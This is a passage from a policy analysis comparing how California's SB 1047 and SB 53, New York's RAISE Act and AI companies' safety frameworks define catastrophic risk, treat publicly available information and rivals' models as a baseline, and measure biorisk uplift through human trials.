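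Another LessWrong commenter, writing under the *Guide to SB 1047*, called the ordinary-person standard "a pretty low bar" because ordinary people aren't good at writing computer viruses. The commenter feared that the bill might make any competent model illegal if users could get around its safeguards, even if the model did more good than harm. The commenter argued that much software is insecure, and that a good coding model could exploit it and cause more than $500 million in damage.

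This confuses what an ordinary person can find with what an ordinary person can do. Under the carve-out, a virus whose code is on a public website may count as accessible even if the person who downloads it could not have written it. A virus that a model writes for a newly found flaw is not on any website, so the carve-out gives the developer no protection, however skilled a person the bill uses as its standard. The commenter was right that the clause would rarely have helped developers of strong coding models. But the bill would not have banned every model that someone could misuse, because its main cyber provision was limited to critical infrastructure and required developers to take reasonable care rather than to prevent every attack.

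Another problem with the broad reading is that much useful help is neither public nor original. A model that finds the mistake in a description of one person's failed experiment has not done new science, but the person could not have looked the answer up, because nobody has written about that experiment. The same applies to advice on which of three contradictory papers to trust for a particular machine. So even under a generous reading of the carve-out, the bill would have covered a good deal of ordinary troubleshooting.

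### How SB 53 changed the carve-out

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of AI policy experts, and SB 53 followed their June 2025 report. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists the public-information exclusion among later changes that narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. These changes also removed independent audits and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Newsom signed the bill on September 29, 2025.

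SB 53's main term, "catastrophic risk", means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The act leaves out risk from a model's information if people can also get that information "in a substantially similar form" from a public source that is not a foundation model. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an online archive of AI laws, reproduces the act's full text.

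Under SB 53, a foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including any later fine-tuning. SB 53 sets no minimum cost, so it may cover models that SB 1047 would not have covered.

SB 53 drops "ordinary person" and "reasonably", which makes the carve-out wider. A method in an obscure but open archive is publicly accessible even if only a specialist would think of looking there, and the developer no longer has to ask what a member of the public could reasonably reach. The change also ends the argument over whether an ordinary person must understand the information, at least in those words.

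The requirement of "a substantially similar form" narrows the exclusion. If a model turns five technical papers into one clear set of instructions, the instructions may not be public even if all the facts in them are. "Substantially" allows for some differences in wording, so a paraphrase of a textbook page should still be excluded. The form is more clearly different when the model has done work that the reader would otherwise have to do, such as selecting, ordering or correcting the material.

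SB 53 also removes all general-purpose AI models, including small ones, from the list of alternative sources. The $50 million chatbot that could help a developer under SB 1047 is a foundation model, so its answers don't make information public under SB 53. A specialised program that only predicts protein shapes probably still counts as a source, because it is not designed for general output.

The table shows how the two carve-outs apply to the same answers. "Counts" means the answer stays within the definition of harm or risk if it meets the other conditions.

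| The model supplies | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A paraphrased page from a common textbook | Excluded | Excluded |
| A method from an open archive that only specialists know about | Probably counts | Excluded |
| One plan built from many public papers | Depends on whether the assessor looks at each fact or the plan | Probably counts |
| An answer found nowhere except in a cheap, free chatbot | Excluded | Counts |
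| An answer found nowhere except in a rival's largest model | Counts | Counts |

SB 53's carve-out is therefore more generous to developers than SB 1047's about obscure sources, but stricter about synthesized information and small AI models. For dangerous biology, the stricter treatment of synthesized information probably matters more, because a novice is more likely to need help combining and explaining papers than finding a single obscure one.

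### What follows from each definition

Falling outside the carve-out would have had more severe consequences under SB 1047 than under SB 53. California's Attorney General could have sued a developer for violating the bill, and sought damages as well as a civil penalty if the violation caused death, injury or property damage or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model at the $100 million minimum, these maximums would have been $10 million and $30 million.

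Under SB 1047, a developer would have been liable for a critical harm only if the Attorney General also showed that the developer had violated one of its duties. But harm that came from public information did not count as a critical harm, no matter how carefully or carelessly the developer had tested the model. This exclusion could therefore have decided a case after an attack, and lawyers for both sides would have looked for the attacker's sources.

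SB 53 mostly requires developers to assess and disclose risk, and does not forbid them from releasing a dangerous model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for handling catastrophic risk and follow it. They must summarise their risk assessments when they release a model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of risks from internal use. The penalty for a violation can be up to $1 million.

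The carve-out also affects which incidents a developer must report. A developer normally has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", which includes harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises. Suppose a group uses a model's advice to build a chemical weapon that kills 60 people. If the developer concludes that the same advice was public in much the same form, it can argue that there was never a catastrophic risk and that it has nothing to report. The state might then not learn of the model's role from the developer, though members of the public can also submit reports.

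It would be better to require a report first and let the state consider the exclusion for publicly accessible information afterwards. Outsiders could check whether information was public, but only if they knew what the model's answer was. The exclusion makes more sense for the published framework, where it spares developers from treating information found in any chemistry textbook as a catastrophic risk.

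A company can still cover more in its own policy than SB 53 requires. If it considers a plan built from public facts dangerous, it can test for such plans or refuse to provide them. It is less clear whether breaking a promise to do so would violate the act. The act penalises a company for failing to follow its "frontier AI framework", but defines that framework as a set of protocols for catastrophic risks. The company could argue that a promise about public information was never part of its framework as the act defines it.

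SB 53's whistleblower protections repeat the carve-out, but their definition of catastrophic risk covers all of a frontier developer's foundation models, so an employee can also report a danger from a small model. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is real, but does not have to prove that nobody has published the information. This gives some protection against a company that uses the carve-out too freely.

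### Harm in combination with other software

Both bills have a second exclusion for harm from a model combined with other software. In SB 1047, it applied unless the covered model made a material contribution to the other software's capacity to bring about or enable the harm. In SB 53, it applies if the frontier model "did not materially contribute to the harm".

The difference matters when a model uses a tool someone else made. Suppose criminals give a model an existing hacking program, and the model picks the targets and runs the program against hospitals. The model has not made the program more capable, so a literal reader could have applied SB 1047's exclusion, even though the bill expressly covered cyberattacks that a model conducts. SB 53's exclusion clearly does not apply, because the model contributed to the harm by choosing the targets and running the attacks.

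The two exclusions give the same result in easier cases. If the criminals used the model only to translate the program's menus, it contributed nothing substantial to the program or the attack. Neither bill would then count the attack against the developer, or against the maker of any other translation software. SB 53's exclusion adds little to the rest of the definition, which already treats a risk as catastrophic only if the developer's activities will materially contribute to the deaths or damage.

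"Materially contribute" is a contribution test, but SB 1047 also had an exclusion that may have been closer to a necessity test. It excluded harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model did not cause or materially enable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* expected judges to decide this in many cases by asking whether the attacker could have caused the harm anyway. Under that approach, if an attacker had two equally good models to choose from, both developers could have had a defence, although neither could have relied on the public-information carve-out. The words "materially enabled" fit a contribution test better, and a court might have preferred that test.

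### Scattered facts, a tutor and an agent

A novice might need eight months to find forty public facts with a search engine, but only a week with a model. This is a difficult case for SB 1047's carve-out for publicly accessible information. If "information" means each fact, the carve-out applies, because an ordinary person could obtain all forty. If it means the finished collection, nobody has published that, and an ordinary person might not be able to assemble it. The plural "sources" slightly favours looking at each fact, since it allows the information to come from many places. "Reasonably" weighs against applying the carve-out, since eight months of searching in several technical fields is a lot to expect of an ordinary person.

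The result is clearer under SB 53. The forty facts are public, but not in a form substantially similar to an organised plan, so the carve-out should not apply. A developer could object that the plan is only a list of facts, each with a close match in print, but that reading would make the words about form nearly redundant, and courts usually try to give every phrase in a statute some effect. The act would still cover the plan only if it amounted to "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a weapon, and a bare list might not.

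Suppose a model spends six months teaching someone microbiology from standard textbooks. It sets exercises and gives a different explanation when the student misunderstands something. By the end, the student's chance of producing a weapon has risen from 2% to 12%. Each explanation resembles something in print, but the student has gained a skill that people rarely get from textbooks alone.

SB 1047 would probably have excluded most of this, if access means being able to obtain the textbooks. But the harm came partly from practice and feedback, which are not obviously "information", so the Attorney General could have argued that the carve-out did not apply to them. That argument would have been risky, because feedback also consists of words that convey facts. Under SB 53, the standard explanations are close enough to the textbooks to be excluded. Comments on the student's own failed cultures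 are more likely to count, because they are not in any book. Ordinary teaching may also fall outside the act because an undergraduate course is not expert-level assistance with a weapon.

These results are defensible, because a law that treated basic science teaching as a catastrophic risk would badly damage education. But patient tutoring can increase p1 more than any single secret can, and a carve-out applied to one answer at a time will miss most of that increase.

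Neither carve-out excludes harm from the actions of an agent, a model that carries out tasks with software or equipment. Suppose the instructions for an attack are on a public website, but few people have the skill or patience to follow them. A chatbot that repeats the instructions has supplied public information, but an agent that follows them has done something the website could not do.

A developer could try to get around this by arguing that an agent's actions are only text, since the agent works by sending written commands to other programs. If each command appears in a public manual, the text might then count as public information. The wording of both bills weighs against this argument. They define AI partly by its ability to generate outputs that influence "physical or virtual environments", but each carve-out applies only to information that the model outputs, so the exclusion is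 narrower than the definition of an output. For example, a command that shuts down a power station may contain public information, but the harm comes from running it.

Computer code is harder to classify. If a model writes an attack program and a person runs it, the program is both information in the model's answer and the tool that carries out the attack. Under both carve-outs, the first question would be whether the same program, or one much like it, is already public. The carve-outs could therefore exclude a copy of well-known malware but not a program written for one company's network.

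SB 53 largely excludes information that helps people carry out cyberattacks. It covers a cyberattack only when the model acts with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". This part of the definition does not apply if a person asks for instructions and carries out the attack, however original the instructions are, or if a person closely supervises an agent throughout. SB 1047 covered both precise instructions for attacks on critical infrastructure and attacks by the model itself. SB 53's exception for public information therefore matters mostly for weapons, where the act covers assistance to people.

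### New York's RAISE Act and export controls

Unlike the California bills, the version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature first passed, in June 2025, had no exclusion for public information. When a human attacker caused the harm, the test was instead whether the developer's activities were a substantial factor, whether the attacker's conduct was foreseeable and whether the developer could reasonably have prevented it. Repeating a library book might not be a substantial factor, but a court could weigh six months of tutoring by a model as a whole.

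Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it much closer to SB 53. It is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. Where the two states use the same definition, a company can make one assessment for both, although New York courts would not have to follow a California ruling.

US export controls have dealt with public information for much longer. The Export Administration Regulations generally do not apply to published unclassified technology, such as material in a library, in a journal open to any subscriber or on a public website. This rule is simpler and more generous than SB 1047's carve-out because it does not depend on whether an ordinary person could find or understand the material. However, it has a limit similar to the distinction between information and action, because the regulations separately restrict Americans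 from supporting certain foreign weapons programmes, whether through services or through controlled goods or technology.

### Who could settle the meaning

SB 1047 never became law, so the meaning of "ordinary person" in the bill is still a question for drafters but not for judges. SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but it provides few ways to get an authoritative interpretation of its carve-out for publicly accessible information. Only the Attorney General can sue for the act's civil penalties. A dispute about the carve-out might also reach a court if an employee sued a company for punishing them for reporting a danger.

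State agencies have little power to clarify the clause. The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the act every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only to the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The Office of Emergency Services can make rules that let developers meet federal incident-reporting standards instead of the state's. Neither task includes deciding when two pieces of information have a substantially similar form.

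Until a court rules on the carve-out, developers will mostly interpret it themselves. A developer that wrongly but reasonably treats information as public has some protection, because the act's ban on misleading statements exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. But the act also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include giving the public and the government early warning of serious risks. That favours a narrow carve-out, so a developer would take a considerable legal risk if it relied on scattered sources to exclude a complete, working plan.

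## Whether other companies' AI models count as part of the baseline

Under California's SB 53, a developer can't excuse its model's answer on the grounds that another chatbot gives the same one. Companies have been less strict in their own policies. Anthropic at first excluded other companies' models from the baseline, but OpenAI later allowed itself to weaken safeguards because of them. Anthropic has since made some of its commitments depend on what competitors do.

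Including other companies' models in the baseline can greatly reduce a model's measured uplift. In the earlier example of a group with two equally good models, including the first model in the baseline reduces the second model's uplift from 29 percentage points to one. A baseline fixed at 2021 or 2023 leaves out rivals' recent models, so a company that uses one has to count the full 29 points when it rates the model. It can still take rivals' models into account later, when it chooses safeguards or decides whether to go ahead. Most of the clauses below apply at that later stage and concern marginal risk, the risk a model adds to what already exists.

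### Anthropic's refusal in 2023

In a footnote to its first policy, Anthropic said it could move a model to a lower safety level if defences improved or dangerous information spread, but that the effects of other companies' language models should not count towards that spread. It wanted to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each company weakens its safeguards because a competitor has done so. Anthropic added that a catastrophic risk from other companies' models would not make it acceptable for its own models to pose one.

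The rule is clear in principle but hard to apply when information is passed from one source to another. If a rival's chatbot reveals a dangerous method and its users post it on a hundred websites, the method becomes more widely available, which would normally raise the baseline. But it spread because of another company's model, which Anthropic said should not count. The exclusion should take priority because Anthropic wrote it as an exception to the general rule, but an assessor would have to find out where the websites got the method.

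*Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund, 2026), a post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, describes an exception in Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy for an "extreme emergency". Anthropic might loosen its restrictions if "a clearly bad actor" was developing AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and if AI would help to stop it. The argument was that the world might need Anthropic's model for defence. Anthropic did not use the argument that later became usual, that its own model would add little to the danger.

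### OpenAI's conditions for weakening safeguards

OpenAI included a section on marginal risk in its April 2025 framework. It applies when another frontier developer develops or releases a system with High or Critical capability without safeguards comparable to OpenAI's. Such a system could raise the risk to the world and limit what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. OpenAI may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only if it meets all of these conditions:

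- It has rigorously confirmed that this has happened.
- It judges that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom, which Anthropic had also cited as a danger in 2023. Unlike Anthropic's rule at the time, OpenAI's lets the company lower its standards in response to a careless competitor, as long as they stay above the competitor's.

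The adjustment doesn't change the model's rating. A model that gives novices enough help relative to the tools of 2021 is still rated High, no matter how many rival models offer the same help. This is an advantage over including rivals' models in the threshold's baseline, because the public can learn both that the model is dangerous and that OpenAI has relaxed its protections.

OpenAI could keep its safeguards more protective than a competitor's and still increase the total risk by relaxing them. Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon, and anyone who fails with one company tries the other. The competitor's safeguards stop 90% of those who try, and OpenAI's stop 99%. If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, ten people get help from the competitor and about one more gets it from OpenAI, for a total of about 11. If OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards so that they stop only 91%, they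 are still more protective than the competitor's. But about eight of the 90 people the competitor turned away now get help from OpenAI, and the total rises to about 18.

The condition about overall risk should prevent this, since 18 is well above 11. But OpenAI itself decides what counts as a meaningful increase. If the rival has no safeguards, both conditions become easy to meet. All 100 people can already get help, so OpenAI would add almost nothing to the total by relaxing its safeguards, and a model that refused only the most blatant requests would still be more protective than the rival's.

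Confirming what a rival has done may also be difficult. OpenAI can download a freely available model and test it thoroughly. If a model runs only on the rival's servers, testers can see which requests it refuses, but they may not see the monitoring that leads the rival to close an account later. They are therefore likely to underestimate the rival's protections. Read carefully, "rigorously confirm" would require OpenAI to ask the other company first or rely on public evidence of what it does.

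OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group also considers other companies' models in its more routine decisions about whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, where one factor is "the baseline risk from other deployments". OpenAI doesn't attach the four conditions from its section on marginal risk to this factor. Read literally, this could allow the group to approve weaker safeguards because of a rival's model without any public acknowledgement. The section on marginal risk would then have little purpose, so it makes more sense to apply its conditions whenever a rival's model is the reason for accepting less protection.

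### How Anthropic's exception became its starting point

Anthropic had meanwhile widened its own exception. Under a footnote in version 2.2 of its policy, which took effect in May 2025, Anthropic might lower its requirements if any frontier developer passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Its stated reason was that "the incremental increase in risk attributable to us would be small". In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and to invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to stay more protective than the competitor.

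METR, which evaluates AI models and helped develop the first safety frameworks, proposed such a clause in 2023, when those frameworks first appeared. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), by Holden Karnofsky, quotes the proposal at length. Under METR's wording, a company could continue only after it had exhausted other ways of preventing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It also had to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Neither Anthropic's footnote nor OpenAI's section requires such a frank statement.

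In February 2026, Anthropic reorganised its whole policy around the problem of competitors. The previous policy committed Anthropic to reducing the absolute risk from its models to an acceptable level, whatever others did. In the current version, from July, Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It reasons that if one company paused to build safeguards and the others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this situation has not yet arisen but is likely enough to prepare for.

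Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. For chemical and biological weapons, it plans to keep protections at least as strong as its existing ones, so a rival's unprotected model is not a reason to remove them. Much stronger security against theft by governments is now only a recommendation. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic used to start with a high level of future safeguards and could lower it if competitors did less, whereas it now starts with a lower level and goes higher if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead.

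Under the new policy, Anthropic can still argue that its models add little to the risk from everyone else's. It calls this a "marginal risk analysis", defined as an argument that the risks from its own systems are relatively lower in view of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Read strictly, "unavoidably" excludes the risk from any model that a rival could still withdraw or that a regulator could order it to withdraw. Anthropic does not say how an assessor should decide which risks are unavoidable.

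If Anthropic finds that the industry-wide risk from systems like its own is high, and goes ahead partly because of a marginal risk analysis, its risk report must cover four more topics. Anthropic must explain what it knows about how its models and safeguards compare with competitors', and how those comparisons affected its assessment. It must also describe any benefits of keeping its models available or developing better ones, and what it has done to raise public awareness and encourage regulation.

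If the analysis plays a "major role" in the decision, Anthropic's board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Otherwise, only the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer need to approve it. This rule applies whether or not the industry-wide risk is high. Anthropic does not say who decides whether a role is major, but the executives who write and approve the report will presumably judge that first.

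Every risk report must also analyse the absolute risk that remains from each threat after safeguards, in keeping with Anthropic's duty to admit significant risk even when its own contribution is small. This duty is meant to expose the excuse that Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), summed up as "you should see the other guy". Anthropic can still use the excuse, but readers should at least learn how large the danger is before they hear that others are just as dangerous.

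### Commitments that depend on competitors

In an appendix, Anthropic lists what it will do in three situations. A "highly capable" model here means one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and release as needed while it still has a significant lead |
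| Strong evidence shows that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong arguments that the risk is contained | Match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it can |
| Strong evidence shows that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

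The commitments do not cover a mix of careful and careless competitors. If five competitors have excellent safeguards and a sixth has poor ones, Anthropic is neither alone in the lead nor facing only careful competitors, so it has not committed to delay. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases the commitments don't cover, but it has not promised to.

Uncertainty about competitors also has opposite effects at the two companies. OpenAI has to confirm that a rival is careless before it relaxes its own safeguards, so they stay in place if it can't tell. Anthropic has to match its competitors or delay only when it has strong evidence that they are careful, and without that evidence it is free to continue. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to know which situation it is in. Because companies rarely let competitors inspect their security, this difference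 could matter more than anything else in the two texts.

The commitments to delay also apply only to highly capable models. A model that was dangerous only because it helped people make weapons would not trigger these commitments, although Anthropic's separate plans for weapons risks would still apply.

### Meta's reference class and other companies

Meta uses other companies' models mainly to predict what its own will be able to do. Early in development, Meta compares a planned model's expected capabilities, uses, computing requirements and form of release with those of existing models, its own and other companies'. The most similar ones become the planned model's "reference class". Meta uses the reference class to track whether the new model is performing as expected, anticipate its risks, and decide which tests it needs and which safeguards might work. If the new model performs better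 than the reference class suggested, Meta can start further tests.

Meta uses a reference class of similar models from other companies as a warning of what its own model may be able to do. If models from two other companies turned out to help novices with laboratory work, Meta would have reason to test for the same ability before its own model was finished. Meta also tests the models in the reference class and publishes the results in its preparedness reports, including how often those models refuse dangerous requests.

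Meta could also use the same results to excuse a lower risk rating. It chooses the reference class for its similarity to the new model, so a comparison between them will tend to show a small difference however dangerous they all are. When Meta judges the risk that remains after safeguards, it also considers evaluations and reported incidents from "other relevant models". A year without incidents would be weak evidence of safety, because attacks of this kind are rare and take time to prepare. Nothing in Meta's description of the reference class allows it to lower a rating because a rival's model is equally dangerous. Its use of a no-AI baseline for "net new" outcomes weighs against doing so, although rivals' models can still reduce the uplift that Meta measures in its studies.

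GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all indicate in their frameworks that they consider marginal risk relative to competitors' models. GovAI thinks measuring marginal risk against some baseline is often appropriate because it shows how much a model increases risk. The baseline could be a person without AI, or one with the models available in 2023, so a company can measure marginal risk without including competitors' current models in the baseline.

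No company appears to have announced that it has lowered its safeguards under one of these clauses. OpenAI's conditions would require it to say so publicly. Karnofsky, who led the work on Anthropic's new policy, wrote in February 2026 that he did not think the company had yet gone ahead with a high-risk system. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's August risk report estimates both the absolute risk from its models and the marginal risk given everyone else's models. Publishing the marginal estimate doesn't mean Anthropic relied on it. According to The Next Web, Anthropic also revised its assessment of the risk its models posed in February from very low to low. That is still below high, although the duty to cover the four extra topics depends on the risk from the whole industry.

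### Would withholding a model prevent anything?

The argument for including other companies' models in the baseline is that if people can already get the same help from those models, withholding it prevents no harm and denies legitimate users a useful product. This holds only if several assumptions are all true.

First, people who want to do harm must be able to get the same help from the rival's model. Two models may be equally capable while one has much better safeguards. In the earlier example, the rival stopped 90 of the 100 people who wanted help with a weapon, so an equally capable model with no safeguards would help 90 more. Even if both models have equally good safeguards, anyone who fails to get help from one can try the other. Fewer extra people get help if the same trick defeats both companies' safeguards, because most of those who can get past one will already have got past the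 other.

A person with two models can also compare their answers. If each model makes a serious mistake in one step out of ten, but not in the same steps, a novice who checks one against the other may notice errors that would have ruined the project. The second model then helps the novice even when the first is free and has no safeguards. This benefit is probably small when the first model is reliable, and larger when neither is.

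The argument also assumes that the rival's help will stay available. A company that runs a model on its own servers can fix a weakness within days, add monitoring or withdraw the model, and a government may be able to force it to. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, nobody can reliably take the copies back. The case for counting a rival is therefore much stronger when its model is free to download. When it is not, a second company that relaxes its safeguards makes the rival's mistake harder to correct, because people could still get help from the second company's model after the rival fixed its own.

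The race-to-the-bottom objection is that companies can use each other's weak safeguards to justify their own. If company A releases an unprotected model and company B relaxes its safeguards in response, each can then say that restoring its own would achieve nothing because the other's model is available. Both would be right, but they could prevent a great deal of harm by restoring their safeguards together. Anthropic's 2025 footnote made such a race easier to start because it applied even to a competitor that was only about to cross a threshold, so two companies could each have cited the other's unreleased model.

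Defenders can reply that one company's restraint may not break this circle. If A has already published its model's weights, B's safeguards can't undo the release, and B may lose customers to A. That is a good argument for a single release but a less convincing one for a general policy, because competitors and regulators can read the policy in advance. If a company promises only to stay slightly ahead of the weakest competitor, everyone can see how far it would lower its safeguards. If it instead promises to keep them whatever others do, it gives rivals no excuse to weaken theirs and shows legislators that the safeguards are practical.

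Anthropic's argument also depends on the claim that a careful company does more good by staying at the frontier than by stopping. This may be true if the company does important safety research on its most advanced models, or if its customers would otherwise switch to a company with worse protections. But the claim concerns the company's benefits as well as the model's risk, and almost any developer could make a similar claim about itself. Requiring Anthropic to state those benefits separately is sensible, because a small marginal risk is still a reason for caution if there is little to gain.

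On this evidence, a company choosing safeguards has good reason to consider a rival's model if that model is equally capable, unprotected and impossible to recall. It has much less reason if the rival's model runs on servers and the rival could still improve it. The rival's model should not lower the rating of the company's own model in either case, because the public would then lose the information it needs to press both companies to do better.

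### The dispute over Anthropic's change

Critics object most to Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause training or releasing models if it could not put the required safeguards in place. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) repeats an executive's explanation to TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". This is close to the argument Anthropic rejected in its 2023 footnote.

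Several people in the LessWrong comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called this a broken promise. One said that Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding the company more than a dozen times. Another said that people had made career decisions because of it. A third complained that a commitment a company can change whenever it becomes inconvenient is not a commitment. Karnofsky replied that a completely new kind of policy was always likely to change a lot, and that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what. In his original post, though, he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

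The earlier exceptions partly support Karnofsky. A careful reader of the 2025 footnote would have known that Anthropic might lower its requirements because of a competitor. But the footnote required a serious danger to arise first, and the company rewrote its policy before that happened. Readers of the 2023 version had even less warning, since it allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency.

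Karnofsky's main defence is that the old commitments were distorting Anthropic's judgement. If the company had declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, it might have had to stop for years, with little visible benefit to the public. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities, although he does not think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions. He expects the company to report more honestly now that admitting a danger no longer forces it to pause. That is plausible, but some pressure remains, because a low estimate of marginal risk can still help justify a release.

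Karnofsky also doubts that a pause would have worked as a warning. Nine months after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards on Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, it still had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was high. He expects this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thinks a company that paused during it would seem to be raising a false alarm. He also thinks some of its competitors would see the pause as an opportunity. Anthropic gave similar reasons in its announcement, adding that the political climate had turned against regulation and that a company could not meet some of the higher security standards alone.

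Williams and Freund are more hopeful about a pause, which they argue would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously and might have led others to act. They don't expect the same effect from a report in which Anthropic admits an unacceptable risk and then justifies releasing the model. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker commitments but not the new reports. Even so, they prefer the new policy to one that Anthropic would not have followed, partly because they already doubted that the company would pause.

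Chris Painter, a director of METR, also had mixed views. In Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* (2026), he praises the emphasis on open reporting but warns of a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually without any single moment that raises alarm. Comparing each model with its competitors makes this more likely, since those models are improving too. The absolute risk figures in Anthropic's reports are the best protection against it, if the company keeps its method stable enough for readers to compare reports over time.

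Karnofsky denies that the change invites a race to the bottom. In his view, no frontier company would have paused for long because of a voluntary policy, so Anthropic gave up little by admitting it, and waiting until the last moment to drop the commitment would have sent a worse signal. He accepts that the public can't leave safety to the companies. Williams and Freund see regulation as the real test of Anthropic's argument, because if only collective action can solve the problem, the company should be pushing for stronger laws. In early 2026, they thought it was doing less than its argument required. Anthropic proposed a federal law that June.

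## How a clause becomes a control group

To apply most of these clauses, a company has to estimate how well people would do without its model. The most direct method is an uplift trial, which works much like a trial of a new medicine. Researchers recruit people who resemble the attacker described in the threshold, randomly split them into two groups and give everyone the same task. The control group has only the baseline resources, while the other group also has the model. The control group's success rate estimates p0, the other group's estimates p1, and the difference is the uplift.

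The rules about what the control group may use put the comparator clause into practice. If the clause names search engines and textbooks, the control group gets a browser and a library. If the baseline includes rivals' models, the control group also gets a rival's chatbot. Random assignment makes the two groups similar on average in skill and determination, but it can't correct for giving the control group the wrong resources. A well-run trial can therefore still measure uplift over a baseline that the company's policy doesn't use.

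In January 2024, OpenAI published an early trial with GPT-4 in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about creating a biological threat. Access to the model raised the experts' average accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, and chance could easily explain either difference. The control group had internet access. This closely matched OpenAI's comparator at the time, which was existing resources such as textbooks and search engines, but it is a poorer match for the 2021 clause that OpenAI uses now.

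Few companies have run such trials. In *Human uplift trials* (2025), the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, compared seven developers and credited only Anthropic with running one, presumably because the comparison covered recent models.

### The planning trial for Claude Opus 4

Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten hired participants up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only "basic internet resources". The other groups also had a version of Claude without its safeguards, so that refusals would not hide what the model could do. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

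People using Opus 4 scored 63% on average and the control group 25%, a ratio of about 2.5, which Anthropic compared with its limit of 2.8. Anthropic had also set a higher threshold, at five times the control group's score, above which it expected significant additional risk. No model could have reached that threshold against this control group, because even perfect plans, scoring 100%, would have given a ratio of four.

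Both averages had a margin of error of 13 percentage points. At the extremes, scores of 50% and 38% would give a ratio of 1.3, and scores of 76% and 12% would give 6.3. The true ratio is unlikely to be at either extreme, but a trial of this size can't reliably distinguish 2.5 from 2.8.

This uncertainty helps explain why Anthropic strengthened the safeguards anyway. Anthropic distinguishes tests that can show a model is below a threshold from tests that can show it has reached one, and a result so close to 2.8 could not show that Opus 4 was below the threshold. Other evidence supported the decision. Deloitte's experts found that the model substantially increased risk in some parts of the process. The model also scored 0.83 on one set of automated virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign of dangerous capability. However, everyone in the planning trial still made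 critical errors.

The trial differed from Anthropic's policy in duration as well as in the year of the internet. The policy assumed up to a year of work, but the participants had two days. More time would probably have helped both groups, and nobody knows which would have gained more.

In *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), Anthropic later gave a different reason for comparing the model with the internet, arguing that the right comparison is with "the most easily accessible alternative". In 2023 that was probably a search engine, but by September 2025 a free chatbot was just as easy to open. Taken literally, this reasoning would let the control group use other companies' chatbots.

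### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Anthropic accepts that trials of written plans are imperfect substitutes for real attempts to make a weapon. In 2024 it ran a small laboratory trial with eight people and basic procedures, and found no uplift. All the participants did surprisingly well, including those with only the internet. If the control group's success rate, p0, is close to one, even an excellent model can raise it only slightly. Anthropic then helped to sponsor a larger and harder trial.

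*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of an experiment with 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants used harmless materials to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The 76 people in the control group could use the internet but not AI tools. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous answers.

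The main measure was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four people with AI models did so (5.2%), as did five in the control group (6.6%). The models gave no uplift on this measure, but the numbers are small. A rough calculation puts the true difference anywhere from about nine percentage points in the control group's favour to six points in favour of the group with models, so the trial can't rule out an uplift above the five-point threshold used as an example at the start of this report.

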